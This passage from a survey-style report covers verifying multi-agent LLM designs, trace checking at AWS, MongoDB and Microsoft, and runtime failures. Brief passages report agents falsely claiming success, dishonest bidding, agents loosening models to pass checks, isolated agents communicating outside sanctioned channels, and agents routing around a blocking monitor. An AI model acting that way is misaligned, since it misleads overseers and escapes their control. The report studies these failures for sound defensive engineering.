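#### Choosing the right repair

Finding a mismatch is easier than knowing how to fix it. In the certificate diagram, the process owner could change the split to start only one path, or change the join to wait for both. Both repairs remove the mismatch, but they describe different processes, and Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues point out that choosing between them requires knowledge of the business.

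Newer tools make errors easier to repair. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker that explains each error and suggests corrections. For agents, a language model could apply such corrections automatically. But if the coding team's planner starts one coder and the reviewer waits for two, the model might fix this by always starting both. The team would no longer get stuck, but every small request would cost twice as much. A person who knows the team's purpose should therefore confirm the repair.

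One fault can also hide another. Prinz and Choi mention this in *BPMNinvest* as a known drawback of tools that search a process's states. If every run gets stuck at an early step, the search never reaches the later ones. Something similar happened with TraceFix's survey-paper design, where the second fault was found only after the first was repaired. A developer therefore has to run the check again after each repair.

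#### How far the error rates apply

These error rates are for faults in diagrams, and nobody recorded how often the faults caused trouble. The SAP diagrams served as blueprints and documentation for people, who can use common sense. For example, a clerk who receives the same certificate request twice will probably ignore the second one. An agent framework follows its graph literally, so the same mismatch is more likely to do harm.

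Agent workflows are also structured differently. Only 33 of the 604 SAP diagrams contained a loop, whereas an agent team with a reviewer almost always has one. Many agent teams are also smaller than the diagrams that failed most often. The 10.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many agent workflows contain errors, but it is good evidence that trained people regularly fail to notice that the processes they draw can't finish properly.

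### What carries over to agents

Most of this evidence comes from people who adopted a method and reported what they found. AWS engineers wrote the accounts of formal methods at AWS, and teams that tried TLA+ and gave up had less reason to write an article. Menzies and colleagues compared phases within projects that all used the same process. None of these studies compared similar projects with and without design checks. The paired test by Xia and colleagues used small models and simulated tasks, but it is more direct evidence than any of these studies because it ran faulty and repaired versions of the same designs.

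The findings about concurrency apply best to multi-agent designs, because rare interleavings cause the same kinds of fault in coding agents as in database servers. AWS's engineers had already reviewed and tested their systems thoroughly, so their experience is strong evidence that tests miss such faults in practice. Developers of multi-agent systems often review and test less, so a checker may find more faults in their designs.

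Writing a specification probably costs less now than it did during AWS's first projects. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* predicted that language models would help developers write specifications, and TraceFix already does this for about $4 per design. Reviewing the specification still takes skill. Newcombe and his co-authors warn that the designer must make sure the model includes the significant aspects of the real system, and a developer who didn't write the specification may have more trouble spotting omissions.

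The link between a design and the running system is weaker for agents than for ordinary software, because agents don't always follow the verified steps in their prompts. At AWS, programmers turn a verified design into ordinary code. In 2015, when colleagues asked how they knew that the code matched the design, the engineers answered "we do not know". Since 2023, AWS has had a tool, PObserve, that compares logs from the running system with the design in P and reports behaviour the design doesn't allow. Agent developers could check their logs in the same way, and the weaker link gives them more reason to.

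## Why have systems with verified designs still failed?

A verified design protects a running system only if the environment behaves as the designers assumed, the code follows the design, and the rules they checked cover everything users depend on. Ordinary software has failed in all three ways, sometimes despite machine-checked proofs of both the design and the code.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The developers of each system had proved that its code for coordinating the servers was correct. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with a misbehaving network and disk.

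| Location | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Nine crashed or hung servers, and two gave wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | Faulty programs could pass the check |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make a faulty program look verified, and one stopped the prover from running |
| Coordination protocols | 0 | None |

Researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. They counted 12 such bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including Cassandra and ZooKeeper. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems have more features and far more users. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented the kind of bug they covered.

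Bugs in a verification tool can make it approve programs that are wrong. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that crashed its prover, and the build tool then reported every program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing a verifier with programs that should fail verification. The coding team's developer could give TLC the design in which the coders take their locks in opposite orders and check that it reports the deadlock.

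### Wrong assumptions about the environment

Five of the 11 shim-layer bugs involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. One of the communication bugs, in Chapar, could unfold like this:

1. Client A stores "NA" under one key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers another copy of client A's first message. A server applies it again, which changes the first key back to "NA".
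4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first.

Client C now sees a reply to a request that seems never to have existed. Chapar's proof was supposed to rule this out, but it assumed a reliable network. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

Verdi had similar problems with its disk and memory. It deleted its old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. It also crashed if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the code that listed the requests that server had missed ran out of stack memory. Verdi's tools had generated this code from a verified function, but the proof covered only the function's result, not the memory it needed.

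Developers can prove some of these assumptions. IronFleet's developers proved that every message would fit the network's size limit. Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts. They also built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Because they designed the tests after finding those bugs, the tests might catch a smaller share of new ones.

In the coding team, the verified design might assume that only the agent holding a lock can release it. Suppose the real lock service also releases any lock after ten minutes, so that a crashed agent can't block the others forever. If coder A needs the repository for twelve minutes, the service gives the lock to coder B while coder A is still working. Both can then write to the repository at once, even though TLC correctly found this impossible in the model.

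### Code that departs from the design

Suppose the coding team's verified design has both coders lock the repository before reserving the test server. A developer later notices that the test server is usually busier and changes coder B's code to reserve it first. Nobody updates the design, so it still passes every check, but the team can deadlock again.

Trace checking can catch this by comparing a system's logs with its design, as AWS's PObserve does. The check fails as soon as the log shows coder B taking the test server first, even if that run never deadlocks. It could also catch language-model agents that depart from correct code and prompts, such as those Xia and colleagues saw taking permitted steps in the wrong order.

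*Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) defines code as conforming to its specification when everything the code can do (B_impl) is something the specification allows (B_spec), or B_impl ⊆ B_spec. Trace checking looks for code behaviour that the specification forbids. Test-case generation works in the opposite direction, turning behaviours in the specification into tests and checking whether the code can follow them.

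#### One success and one failure at MongoDB

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes attempts to use both methods at MongoDB, a database company. Two engineers spent ten weeks on trace checking for the main database server, using an existing TLA+ specification of how servers learn which changes a majority of them have stored. They had hoped to check all 423 handwritten tests of this part of the server, but checked only five of them and one randomised test before abandoning the project. Of the five handwritten tests, one passed.

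Recording the server's state was the hardest part. The server does many things at once, and the logging code needed several locks to record a consistent state. Taking those locks in the wrong order could have deadlocked the server. Finding safe places to log took about a month.

The specification was also too simple. It allowed only one leader at a time, while the real system can briefly have two. In one randomised run, a known bug violated the specification after four steps, which left the remaining 2,683 steps unchecked. A design simple enough to search completely may lack the detail needed to compare it with real logs. Adding detail to this specification helped with some mismatches, but it increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

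Test-case generation worked for a separate product that synchronises data between devices. One engineer spent four weeks specifying how it merges conflicting changes to a list and writing a program to generate tests. TLC worked through every case in which three devices each make one change to a three-item list, which produced 4,913 tests. All of them passed, and together they covered all 86 branches of the relevant code, compared with 18 for the 36 handwritten tests and 79 for about eight million random ones. TLC had also exposed an infinite loop in the merging rules, and the engineers then found the same bug in the existing code.

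The merging code was small, about 1,000 lines, and the order in which devices sent their changes didn't affect the result. The engineer had also copied the specification almost directly from the code, so it is less impressive that the two matched. The tests were most useful for a new version in another programming language, which had to merge changes in exactly the same way.

An agent developer could generate tests for the wiring code by replacing each language model with a stand-in that makes the choices the test requires. These tests would show whether the wiring can follow the design, but not whether the real models will follow it.

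#### Six bugs at Microsoft

Trace checking worked better for Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the software behind a cloud service for tamper-proof records. CCF's servers keep identical logs using a modified version of Raft, a published protocol. In Raft, a leader adds entries to the log, and an entry becomes final once a majority of servers have stored it. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) compared CCF's code with a TLA+ specification in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*.

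They added 15 logging statements to the code and had TLC look for a sequence of steps in the specification that fits the log. The log omits some events, such as lost messages, so TLC may fill the gaps with any event that the specification permits. The log passes if at least one permitted sequence fits it, so TLC can stop at the first match. This cut the time for one check from about an hour to less than a second.

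Howard and colleagues think the MongoDB team struggled partly because it didn't let TLC fill gaps in the logs this way. According to Davis, the team knew about this option but worried that it would let bugs through. Both have a point, because the less a log records, the easier it is to match it to some behavior the specification permits, even if the system has a bug.

The work on CCF exposed six serious bugs:

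| Bug | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| When the group of servers was changing, an election counted old and new members together instead of requiring a majority of each | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could treat an earlier leader's entry as final too soon | Comparing the code with the specification |
| A rejection message could cause a leader to treat entries as final | Trace checking, then simulation |
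| An outdated message could cause a server to delete final entries | Trace checking |
| A server could confirm entries that might not match the leader's | Trace checking, while investigating the previous bug |
| A departing server could stop responding too early and leave the others stuck | Simulation, after the team made the specification more realistic |

The rejection bug shows how trace checking and model checking complement each other. Trace checking found a leader in the logs lowering its record of how many entries another server had stored, which the specification didn't allow. The mismatch alone wasn't enough to tell whether this was harmful, so the team changed one line of the specification to match the code and ran a simulation. It found a 34-state counterexample that violated one of the main safety properties.

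Existing tests had triggered the bug that deleted final entries, but they passed because they didn't check for it. Trace checking compares every recorded step with the specification, so testers don't have to guess where to look. It still covers only recorded runs, and CCF's detailed logging was active only in testing.

Some of these bugs were departures from Raft, which has its own proof. The programmers had accidentally omitted one of Raft's checks, and two other bugs came from how they implemented optimisations that Raft's designers had suggested. But the team wrote the specification years after starting the code, so CCF doesn't show how often programmers depart from a design they have just verified.

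The team fixed all six bugs before they affected customers, partly thanks to luck. The election bug caused no harm in production because operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time.

Trace checking for the main protocol took about two months of engineering work, including improvements to TLC. A second, simpler specification took about one week. MongoDB's engineers had expected each new specification to take nearly as much work as the first, so the effort seems to depend heavily on how closely the specification resembles the code.

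AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write TLA+ models of 48 existing systems, add logging and correct the models until they matched the code. The agents found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the real code. The researchers reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68 so far. Since the agents derive each model from the code, this process doesn't test whether the code follows an earlier design. The agents can also pass the log check by loosening a model until it accepts every log, so Specula uses the TLC model checker to check that the model can't reach forbidden states.

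Another approach is to measure how closely a system follows its design. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) proposes a percentage that developers can track. A falling score could reveal gradual drift, but one unauthorised merge among thousands of correct steps might barely change it.

### Properties that nobody specified

Code that follows its specification can still fail if the specification is incomplete. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once, but the code did so anyway by detecting repeated requests. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. An application that relied on the feature could then have processed the same payment twice.

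IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that applications could filter out repeats themselves. They didn't consider it a bug because they had set out to prove linearizability, which, as they understood it, didn't include this requirement. Fonseca and colleagues had expected it to be covered. Users can easily make the same mistake if they know only that a system is "verified" and not which rules its developers checked.

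Specifications can also leave out what should happen after an error. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used distributed data systems. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or their data. In 92% of these, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly.

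| Cause | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system unnecessarily | 8% |
| The error-handling code was unfinished | 2% |
| Another mistake that would have shown up whenever the error-handling code ran | 23% |
| A complex mistake in error handling | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

In one case, a programmer had left only a log message and a "TODO" note where the error-handling code should have been. When the error occurred, jobs hung across a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the operator had to log in to each machine to stop them.

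None of the five systems was formally verified, and Yuan and colleagues didn't examine the systems' designs, so the 92% isn't the share of failures caused by incomplete specifications. Their sample also leaves out errors that the software handled correctly. Among the other 150 failures, only 25% involved faulty error handling. Still, checking only normal operation would miss the conditions behind most of the worst failures in the study.

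*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a payment system in which model checking found seven gaps, all in how the system handled failures. In two tests against a simulated payment service, the real code charged $16.80 for orders worth $21.80 and marked them as paid.

A model doesn't have to be large to include such failures. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the 198 failures they studied could occur with three machines or fewer, and 90% needed no more than three events, such as a server restarting or becoming unreachable. Some mistakes can be found without a model. A simple program that looked for empty, unfinished or overly drastic error handling would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. A similar check could look for ignored tool errors in code that connects agents.

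In the coding team, the designer might verify that every piece goes through the test step before it reaches the reviewer. Suppose the test server crashes, and the program that runs coder B logs the error and carries on. The piece has gone through the test step, as the rule requires, but the reviewer receives untested code. TraceFix's standard checks wouldn't catch this, because none of them covers test results. To catch it, the designer would have to include a crash as a possible result of the test step and require a passing result before review.

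## What can change or go wrong once the agents are running?

Crashes are easy to foresee, so a designer can include a crashed test server in a model of the system. Much else is unknown until the agents run, such as whether a language model will follow its instructions, how long a call will take and, in some systems, which agents will exist. The table lists six of these uncertainties, the pre-deployment result each one undermines, and what developers can do about it.

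| What can happen during a run | Early result it undermines | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| An agent skips or reorders steps | The order of steps that a model checker verified | A monitor, or moving the order into code |
| A message has the right form but false content | Agreement between the types of data sent and expected | A check of the content after each step |
| A call never returns | Proofs of progress that assume every call ends | A timeout |
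| An agent acts on information that has since changed | Rules checked on a model in which nothing changes while an agent thinks | A version check before saving |
| The team gains agents or connections | Any result about the old graph | Verifying the new graph, or fixing the topology |
| Agents communicate outside the design's channels | Any result that depends on who can influence whom | Closing other routes, or adding them to the design |

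### Skipped and reordered steps

A model checker can verify the order of steps in a design, but language-model agents often receive that order as text in a prompt. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model follows such a rule only with some probability, and that beyond a certain point extra rules compete for its attention. It proposes putting the order into ordinary code and calling the model only where a step needs judgement, as ZipperGen does.

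*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) measured how well seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, followed procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic, so failures reflected trouble following the procedure rather than missing knowledge. Every model scored lowest on the overall order of calls, one of six aspects scored, which also included choosing the right branch and making the right number of calls.

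A monitor then checked each call before it ran. One version blocked a forbidden call with a warning, but let it through if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models followed the procedures better with this monitor, while two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four models, it gave worse results than the milder monitor or no monitor, because agents couldn't recover from their mistakes. So if coder B asks for the test server first, rejecting the request and naming the right lock is probably better than stopping coder B altogether.

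An agent can reach the correct result but carry out the steps in the wrong order. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested customer-service agents for a telecoms company. The agents had to diagnose a problem before intervening and obtain the customer's consent. An ordinary agent both solved the problem and followed every required step in 17.5% of 160 runs. The paper's system, which guides the agent through the whole workflow, raised this to 56.2%.

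Steps can also take effect out of order even when the model requests them in the right order. Khan found this in ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running tool calls, which starts all the calls from one turn at the same time. The task was to create a database, prepare it, load data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several of these calls at once in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the calls took effect in a different order from the one requested. When the call to switch on live traffic finished first, traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet.

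Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so 22 out of 30 is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one call at a time and never had the problem. The conversation record always listed the results in the intended order, so a monitor that reads only the record would miss the fault. Running the calls one after another eliminated the fault.

### Messages with the right form and false content

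A wiring check can confirm that coder A sends code to the reviewer rather than a link, but it can't confirm that the code works. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults that produce an explicit error, such as a timeout, from those that return a well-formed but incorrect value.

Retrying helps agents recover from some tool faults more than others. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with a fault in one response. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. Most failures came from agents confidently using wrong tool output rather than from crashes. For the weakest agent, retrying raised the success rate after timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%. When the data was outdated, the same agent succeeded only three or four times out of ten, whichever remedy was tried. A retry is little help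 if the agent has no sign that anything is wrong, or if the second response is as outdated as the first.

Agents can also give false information about themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran auctions whose rules make honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid its true valuation in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one. A monitor placed between the agents can check a bid's format but not whether it is honest, because the true valuation is private to the bidder.

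### Checks written into the plan

Where the planner knows what a good result looks like, it can write that down as a test. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called VeriMAP that works this way:

1. A planner splits the task into subtasks, names the output of each one and writes checks for it. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are questions for a language model.
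2. Another agent carries out a subtask without seeing the overall task.
3. A verifier runs all the checks on the output. If one fails, the agent tries again with the error message, up to three times by default.
4. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again from the beginning. The default limit is five rounds.

In the coding team, the planner could attach a test to each piece, and the piece would reach the reviewer only after passing it. The design specifies when the tests run, but what they check depends on the request.

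In the main trial, GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and the cheaper GPT-4o mini did the rest. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last column gives the percentage of all tasks in which a wrong result passed VeriMAP's checks.

| Tasks | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Plan without checks | Plan with a general-purpose checker | VeriMAP | Wrong result passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on several news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 21.2 |
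| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 2.1 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| School maths | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| Olympiad maths | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 55.4 |

VeriMAP did much better than the same kind of team without checks. Its advantage over a single GPT-4.1 agent was smaller, at 0.4 percentage points in olympiad maths and about three of the 74 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard. The advantage also depended on which model was the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent.

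A check written for a specific task can catch a mistake that a general-purpose checker misses, as happened with one olympiad problem. The problem asked for a value of x that never solves the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The agents in both teams proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. The general-purpose checker accepted the answer. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python check that looked for remaining unknowns in the expression, and this check exposed the mistake.

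Such successes were rare in olympiad maths. VeriMAP got 58.8% of the problems wrong, and its checks passed a wrong result in 55.4% of all problems, so they missed about 94% of its failures. On the programming tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, they missed about 39%. Running a program exposes many faults, but a wrong mathematical answer can pass every test the planner wrote. The checks on BigCodeBench-Hard were also sometimes too strict, and rejected correct work in 21.6% of tasks.

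Starting a maths problem over is harmless. In the coding team, though, a step in the abandoned plan might already have merged code, so the new plan would have to account for that.

### Calls that never return

ZipperGen's guarantee against deadlock assumes that every action returns. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tests a similar assumption for agents that use a command line. Many commands prompt for a reply before they act, and may wait forever if none comes.

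In a study of six developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a commercial product, time limits ended only 81 of 52,953 commands. At least 27 of the 81 were loops that agents had written to wait for something else, such as a build. Unfinished calls were more common in public records of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Depending on how the agent's software connected to programs, 0.7% to 6.6% of calls hadn't returned when the software checked, and 8.5% to 56.1% of trials had at least one such call. Some of those programs may just have needed more time.

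Products handle slow commands differently. Claude Code moved a slow command to the background after 120 seconds, OpenCode stopped it after 120 seconds, and mini-SWE-agent stopped it after 30 seconds. Goose, Aider and Terminus 2 had no time limit. The same team design could therefore get stuck in one product and recover in another.

Yang and colleagues also tried to predict from a command's text whether it would wait for input. On unfamiliar programs, their best predictor had an average precision of only 0.395 to 0.477, where 1 is perfect. They conclude that the agent's software has to detect such waits during the run.

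Most of the products tested keep the agent from getting stuck waiting by closing the program's input, which makes the program fall back on a default. But with the input closed, 18 of 156 commands reported success without doing what the agent had asked. For example, a command to delete files left them in place.

RECEIPT keeps the input open, checks the operating system to see what each program is waiting for, and tells the agent. It identified 85% of the tested waits and raised no false alarms. Across five models, agents falsely claimed success 9 times with RECEIPT and 34 times when the input was closed.

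*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a timeout can occur after a server has started or even finished the action. If coder A's merge request times out, repeating it could merge the code twice, and giving up could leave the code unmerged. Coder A can check the repository first, but a service that is slow to show changes may still return the old state.

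Time limits on individual calls also miss an agent that keeps taking turns without making progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that sent a question to the wrong coworker, then spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Only a limit on the whole task, or a check that the message had reached the right person, would have helped.

### Information that has since changed

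The travel agent that booked a flight for an outdated date had acted on what Khan calls a stale generation, or stale read. Suppose that agent i reads a shared variable c at time rᵢ and saves its result at time wᵢ, while agent j writes to c at time wⱼ. Agent i's read is stale if

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ, and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote.

If coder A reads the specification at time 0, the planner replaces it at time 1, and coder A submits its code at time 2, the condition holds. A database usually completes an update quickly, but a language model may spend seconds or minutes between reading and saving, which leaves much more time for another agent to change what it read.

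Khan wrote a program that finds stale reads in a log of reads and writes, and used a verification tool to prove that the program matches the definition of a stale read. He then ran three small teams with GPT-4o under three arrangements, with 100 sessions for each combination of team and arrangement. The table shows the share of sessions with a stale read.

| Team | No protection | Locks | Version check before saving |
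|---|---|---|---|
| Editor and reviewer working on one document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner followed by executor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reporter, triager and engineer handling a ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The version check rejects a result if the data behind it has changed. It missed 3% of the ticket sessions because it applied only to agents that saved something, and a triager could read an outdated ticket and pass on its decision without saving anything.

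These rates reflect how Khan set up the teams, so they don't show how common stale reads are in practice. In six further teams modelled on public examples, stale reads occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 others. Khan also found none in the 600 of 1,242 public MAST traces that he could convert, but few of those traces involved agents reading and writing the same data.

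A design check can find where stale reads are possible. In 6 of 16 common topologies, one agent could read a variable in the same round that another wrote to it. Khan ran these six with the agents working simultaneously, and every run contained a stale read. The other ten topologies produced none. The results were the same with three different models.

The graph doesn't show whether a stale read will affect an agent's output. Khan gave agents the current value in place of the old one and compared their decisions. The reviewer changed its verdict in all 43 cases and the engineer changed its solution in 18 of 33, but the editor's text showed no relevant difference in any of 100. A developer could therefore apply version checks to reviewers first.

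Each rejected result wastes about one generation by the model. In a test with GPT-4o mini, the extra token use was about 1.08 times the rejection rate, so rejecting 10% of results would increase token use by about 11%. Version checks therefore add few tokens unless agents often touch the same data.

Plans and tools can change in the same way. Khan had a supervisor withdraw some plans after another agent had already acted on them. In all 120 sessions where this happened, the outdated result remained unless the system also cancelled work that depended on the plan. Cancelling can't undo effects outside the system, such as an email that an agent has already sent. An agent may also choose a tool that someone removes before the agent calls it. Keeping the same list of tools throughout an operation prevents this, as long as the old tool still works.

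### New agents and connections

In Claude Code, the model can decide turn by turn which subagents to start, and research systems go further. In *OpenSage* (2026), an agent uses a tool to describe the subagent it wants, and the system builds it, assigns its tools and adds it to a shared pool. Each subagent can create others, and those working in parallel can write to a shared message board. *AgentSpawn* (2026) starts specialised agents when a task turns out to be complex, which the paper describes as turning static graphs into dynamic trees.

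If a planner can start new agents while the system is running, no complete topology exists before deployment. For example, coders A and B might follow a verified order in which they take the repository before the test server. If the planner then starts a coder C that takes the test server first, the team can deadlock.

A subagent can also end while other work still depends on it. Yang and colleagues found that when a Claude Code subagent started a program in background mode, the program stopped once the subagent returned its answer. If a subagent starts a long test this way and reports back before the test ends, the test may never finish, and the main agent may not detect the failure.

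One option is to verify the new graph before the change takes effect. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete recheck after every change as a strong choice for small graphs. For larger ones, it proposes checking only the parts that the change affects. Structural checks like Agentproof's are fast enough to repeat every time. A full search for deadlocks is harder to repeat, because each new agent can multiply the number of states.

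The recheck also has to start from what the agents are doing now. Suppose both coders lock the repository before the test server, and the planner reverses that order. If coder A already holds the repository under the old rule when coder B takes the test server under the new one, each waits for the other. A search that starts with both locks free would miss this deadlock, because either rule is safe on its own.

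Another option is to restrict what new agents may do. In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026), each subagent gets a budget and a fixed list of allowed operations, data sources, message formats and effects. If it needs anything else, the system creates another subagent with its own limits. This keeps any one agent from accumulating powers, but the paper doesn't claim that the agents' answers will be correct. Two agents that stay within their limits can also still deadlock. ZipperGen rules out deadlocks over messages in workflows that a model writes during a run, but the designer has to supply the list of workers.

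The simplest option is to fix the topology in advance. The developer could allow at most three coders and verify the team with one, two and three coders. Larger requests would then take longer, because some pieces would wait for a free coder.

### Topologies learned from examples

Some systems learn their topology before deployment by trying out roles and connections on sample tasks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tested whether such a topology still works when the tasks change. It used AFlow, which builds up a workflow step by step, and AgentDropout, which starts with many connections and removes the less useful ones. Each method learned a topology from at most 100 questions of one type, and the resulting system then answered questions of six types. The table shows some of the accuracies for AgentDropout with the open-weight model GPT-oss-20B.

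| Learned from | Legal | Detective | Multi-document | Science | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the test | 63.5% | 47.9% | 58.4% | 38.9% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Legal questions | 63.5% | 44.2% | 57.4% | 41.8% | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.6% | 0.5% | 41.5% | 0.1% | 15.7% | 72.5% |
| All six types | 60.2% | 46.7% | 52.9% | 41.1% | 64.4% | 75.3% |

The commonsense topology failed badly because it was trained on yes-or-no questions. Its agents kept answering "true" or "false" when a question called for a number or a choice among several options.

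The legal topology transferred well, although So and colleagues present it as an example of overfitting. They cite its drop in accuracy from 63.5% on legal questions to an average of 55.8% on other types of question. But topologies trained on those other types averaged only 56.3% on them, so accuracy fell almost entirely because those questions are harder.

Replacing a topology's connections with ones learned from other types of question lowered performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, while replacing its roles lowered it by 13.0. A check of the connections alone would therefore miss most of the problem, because the connections can be valid while the role descriptions don't suit the task.

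So and colleagues also describe "illusory coordination", in which a team gets the right answer although its agents don't work together as intended. In one case, an agent that was supposed to validate earlier work ignored it and solved the problem again. A language model sorted the errors in 100 logs into MAST's failure modes, and 59.1% fell into six types related to roles or connections. So and colleagues' own measure of how well agents keep to their roles is less convincing because it compares the wording of an agent's answer with its role description. A good physics answer from an agent with a legal role would score badly.

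Learning from all six types helped GPT-oss-20B, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B the same approach scored only 5.6% on science and 12.7% on commonsense questions. The study didn't include agents that use tools. Since these topologies stay fixed after training, a developer can verify them like any other design, but would still need to test them on each new type of task.

### Routes outside the design

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other. A list of message channels fully describes how a team communicates only if the agents have no other way to exchange information.

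Information flow that the design omits can matter even when no agent is malicious. If two reviewers are supposed to review code independently, but the second can read the first one's notes in the repository, their agreement is weaker evidence that the code is good. The design shows two separate reviews, and Xie and colleagues' connection matrix would have a 0 for the link from the first reviewer to the second, even though information flows between them.

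The monitor in TraceFix rejects messages that the topology doesn't allow, but it covers only the channels that pass through it. To limit other channels, developers can give agents separate workspaces and only the access they need. If agents have to share a resource, developers can include it as a possible channel when they verify the team.

### What runtime monitors cannot do

A monitor can examine only the path a run takes. Xia and colleagues' faulty design for parallel development never deadlocked in nine runs, so a monitor would have had no deadlock to report. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge the same limit in their system, which checks individual messages but does not prove what other messages could lead to.

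A monitor also can't report a breach of a liveness rule, such as "every merge eventually leads to a test", while the team is still working. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules only after the run. A developer who needs an earlier warning has to set a deadline, such as requiring the test before the next merge.

A monitor may also act too late. Once each coder holds one lock and waits for the other's, a monitor can break the deadlock only by making one of them release its lock and perhaps lose its work. To prevent the deadlock, the monitor would have to reject coder B's first request. That request looks harmless unless the monitor already has a rule about lock order, and a design check is a good way to find that rule.

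Detecting a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure good results either. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

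Monitors that learn what normal runs look like don't need a rule for every fault. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) trained one on features such as running time, token use and the text that agents produce. It raises an alarm when a run differs too much from the patterns it has learned. They say it isn't designed to recognise incomplete or incorrect verification, so it could miss a reviewer that approves bad code in the usual time and the usual words. If a team keeps creating new kinds of agents, harmless changes might set off alarms.

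## Is it better to verify the design first, or to build quickly and test?

Since so much depends on what agents do once they run, a developer could skip the design check, build a rough version of the team and fix whatever breaks. AI has made this faster, because agents can rewrite code in hours. Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that, in small projects, a late fix takes little more work than an early one. And developers may not know which coordination problems matter until they have watched the agents work.

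### What two companies learned by running agents

Anthropic developed its research system by building and testing it. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The developers watched simulated runs step by step and fixed most of these faults by changing the prompts. For example, they now instruct the lead agent to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. They recommend starting with about 20 test questions, because an early prompt change can raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and a difference that large is visible even in a small test.

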